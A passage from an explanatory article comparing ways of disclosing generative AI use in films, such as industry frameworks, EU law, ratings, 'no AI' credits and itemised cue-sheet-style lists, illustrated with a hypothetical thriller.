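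The categories reflect a real difference in how people work, but viewers can't see it. Two identical shots could belong in different categories because one artist spent a week on hers and the other typed a sentence. Some tools are also hard to classify. The group counts upscaling as a utility, yet the upscaler used on *Here* generated new details in response to a prompt. The framework also links each category to copyright, and says people can own work made through human generative workflows. But the Copyright Office looks at what a person contributed to the particular work, so the label wouldn't determine whether anyone can own it.

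The middle category suits companies that want film-makers to feel comfortable with generative tools. A Google vice-president, Mira Lane, helped with the talks, and the document's main example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, which used a Google model. A committee of storyboard artists might have drawn the distinction differently, though Google's involvement doesn't make it wrong.

Some productions have instead advertised that they did not use AI. The closing credits of the horror film *Heretic* (2024) stated that its makers had used no generative AI. A24, which now has a partnership with Google DeepMind, released it. The credits of Vince Gilligan's series *Pluribus* (2025) stated that humans had made the show. A credit like this is short and clear, and it rewards film-makers who avoid the technology. But it is also a promise about the work of hundreds of people, many of whom the director has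 never met. Eli Roth got the facts wrong about a few cartoons in his own film. Unless the production has asked everyone at its vendors, a director who promises that none of them used generative AI takes a much bigger risk.

The most informative option is to list each task that used AI and what the AI did in it. Productions already do something similar for music with a cue sheet, which records every piece in a film, its length and its composer, so that the right people get paid. In 2024 the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers, recommended keeping the same sort of record for generated material. Hannan also thinks disclosures could help awards voters in categories such as music, and make-up, where artists now do some of the work digitally.

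The drawbacks are that few viewers would read four pages about mattes and that vendors would not want competitors to read about their methods. A list could describe the tasks without naming the tools.

### One film under each scheme

A hypothetical two-hour thriller, made in English in 2027, uses a machine-learning tool to remove the background behind the star in 200 shots. A model generates one ten-second shot of a flooded city, about 0.14% of the running time. For the Spanish version, software copies the star's voice and redraws his lips, with his consent.

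| Scheme | Background removal | The generated flood | The Spanish dub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | No notice | Probably no notice | Probably a notice, on the Spanish version |
| Duke's AI rating | Lowest tier | Possibly a higher tier for the whole film | Unclear |
| Kennedy group's framework | Utility technique | Depends on how closely an artist controlled it | Depends on whether a person performed the Spanish lines |
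| "No generative AI" credit | Allowed | Rules out the credit | Rules out the credit, at least in Spanish |
| Itemised list | One line | One line | One line |

The schemes agree only that background removal is minor, and they differ most over the flood. Under European law, viewers would probably not be told about it. Under the Duke proposal, those ten seconds might put the thriller in the same tier as a film generated entirely by a model, unless the MPA also set a minimum length. The shot would certainly disqualify the film from the "no generative AI" credit. If the director replaced it with a miniature city in a water tank, the English version could carry the credit despite its 200 AI-assisted shots.

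The dub matters more to European regulators because it changes a performance. It seems right that people in Madrid would learn that software had altered the star's voice, while people watching in English in Manchester would have no reason to know. If the software had only drafted the Spanish translation and a voice actor had performed it as usual, there would be no deep fake to disclose, but a single checkbox marked "AI dubbing" would not distinguish between the two cases.

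A rating or a "no AI" credit reduces all this to one fact about the film, and the two would give viewers quite different impressions of the same thriller. An itemised list keeps the detail but is too long for a poster. It is probably sensible to use a list and a short notice for different readers. The producer would keep the full list, collect each vendor's entries before paying the final bill, and show it to the Academy or an insurer on request. Viewers would see a one-sentence notice only where AI had altered or invented a performance, or generated events in a documentary. The Spanish version of the thriller would open with a line about the star's voice. Viewers curious about the flood could check the film's website, where the production would publish the list without the names of the tools.
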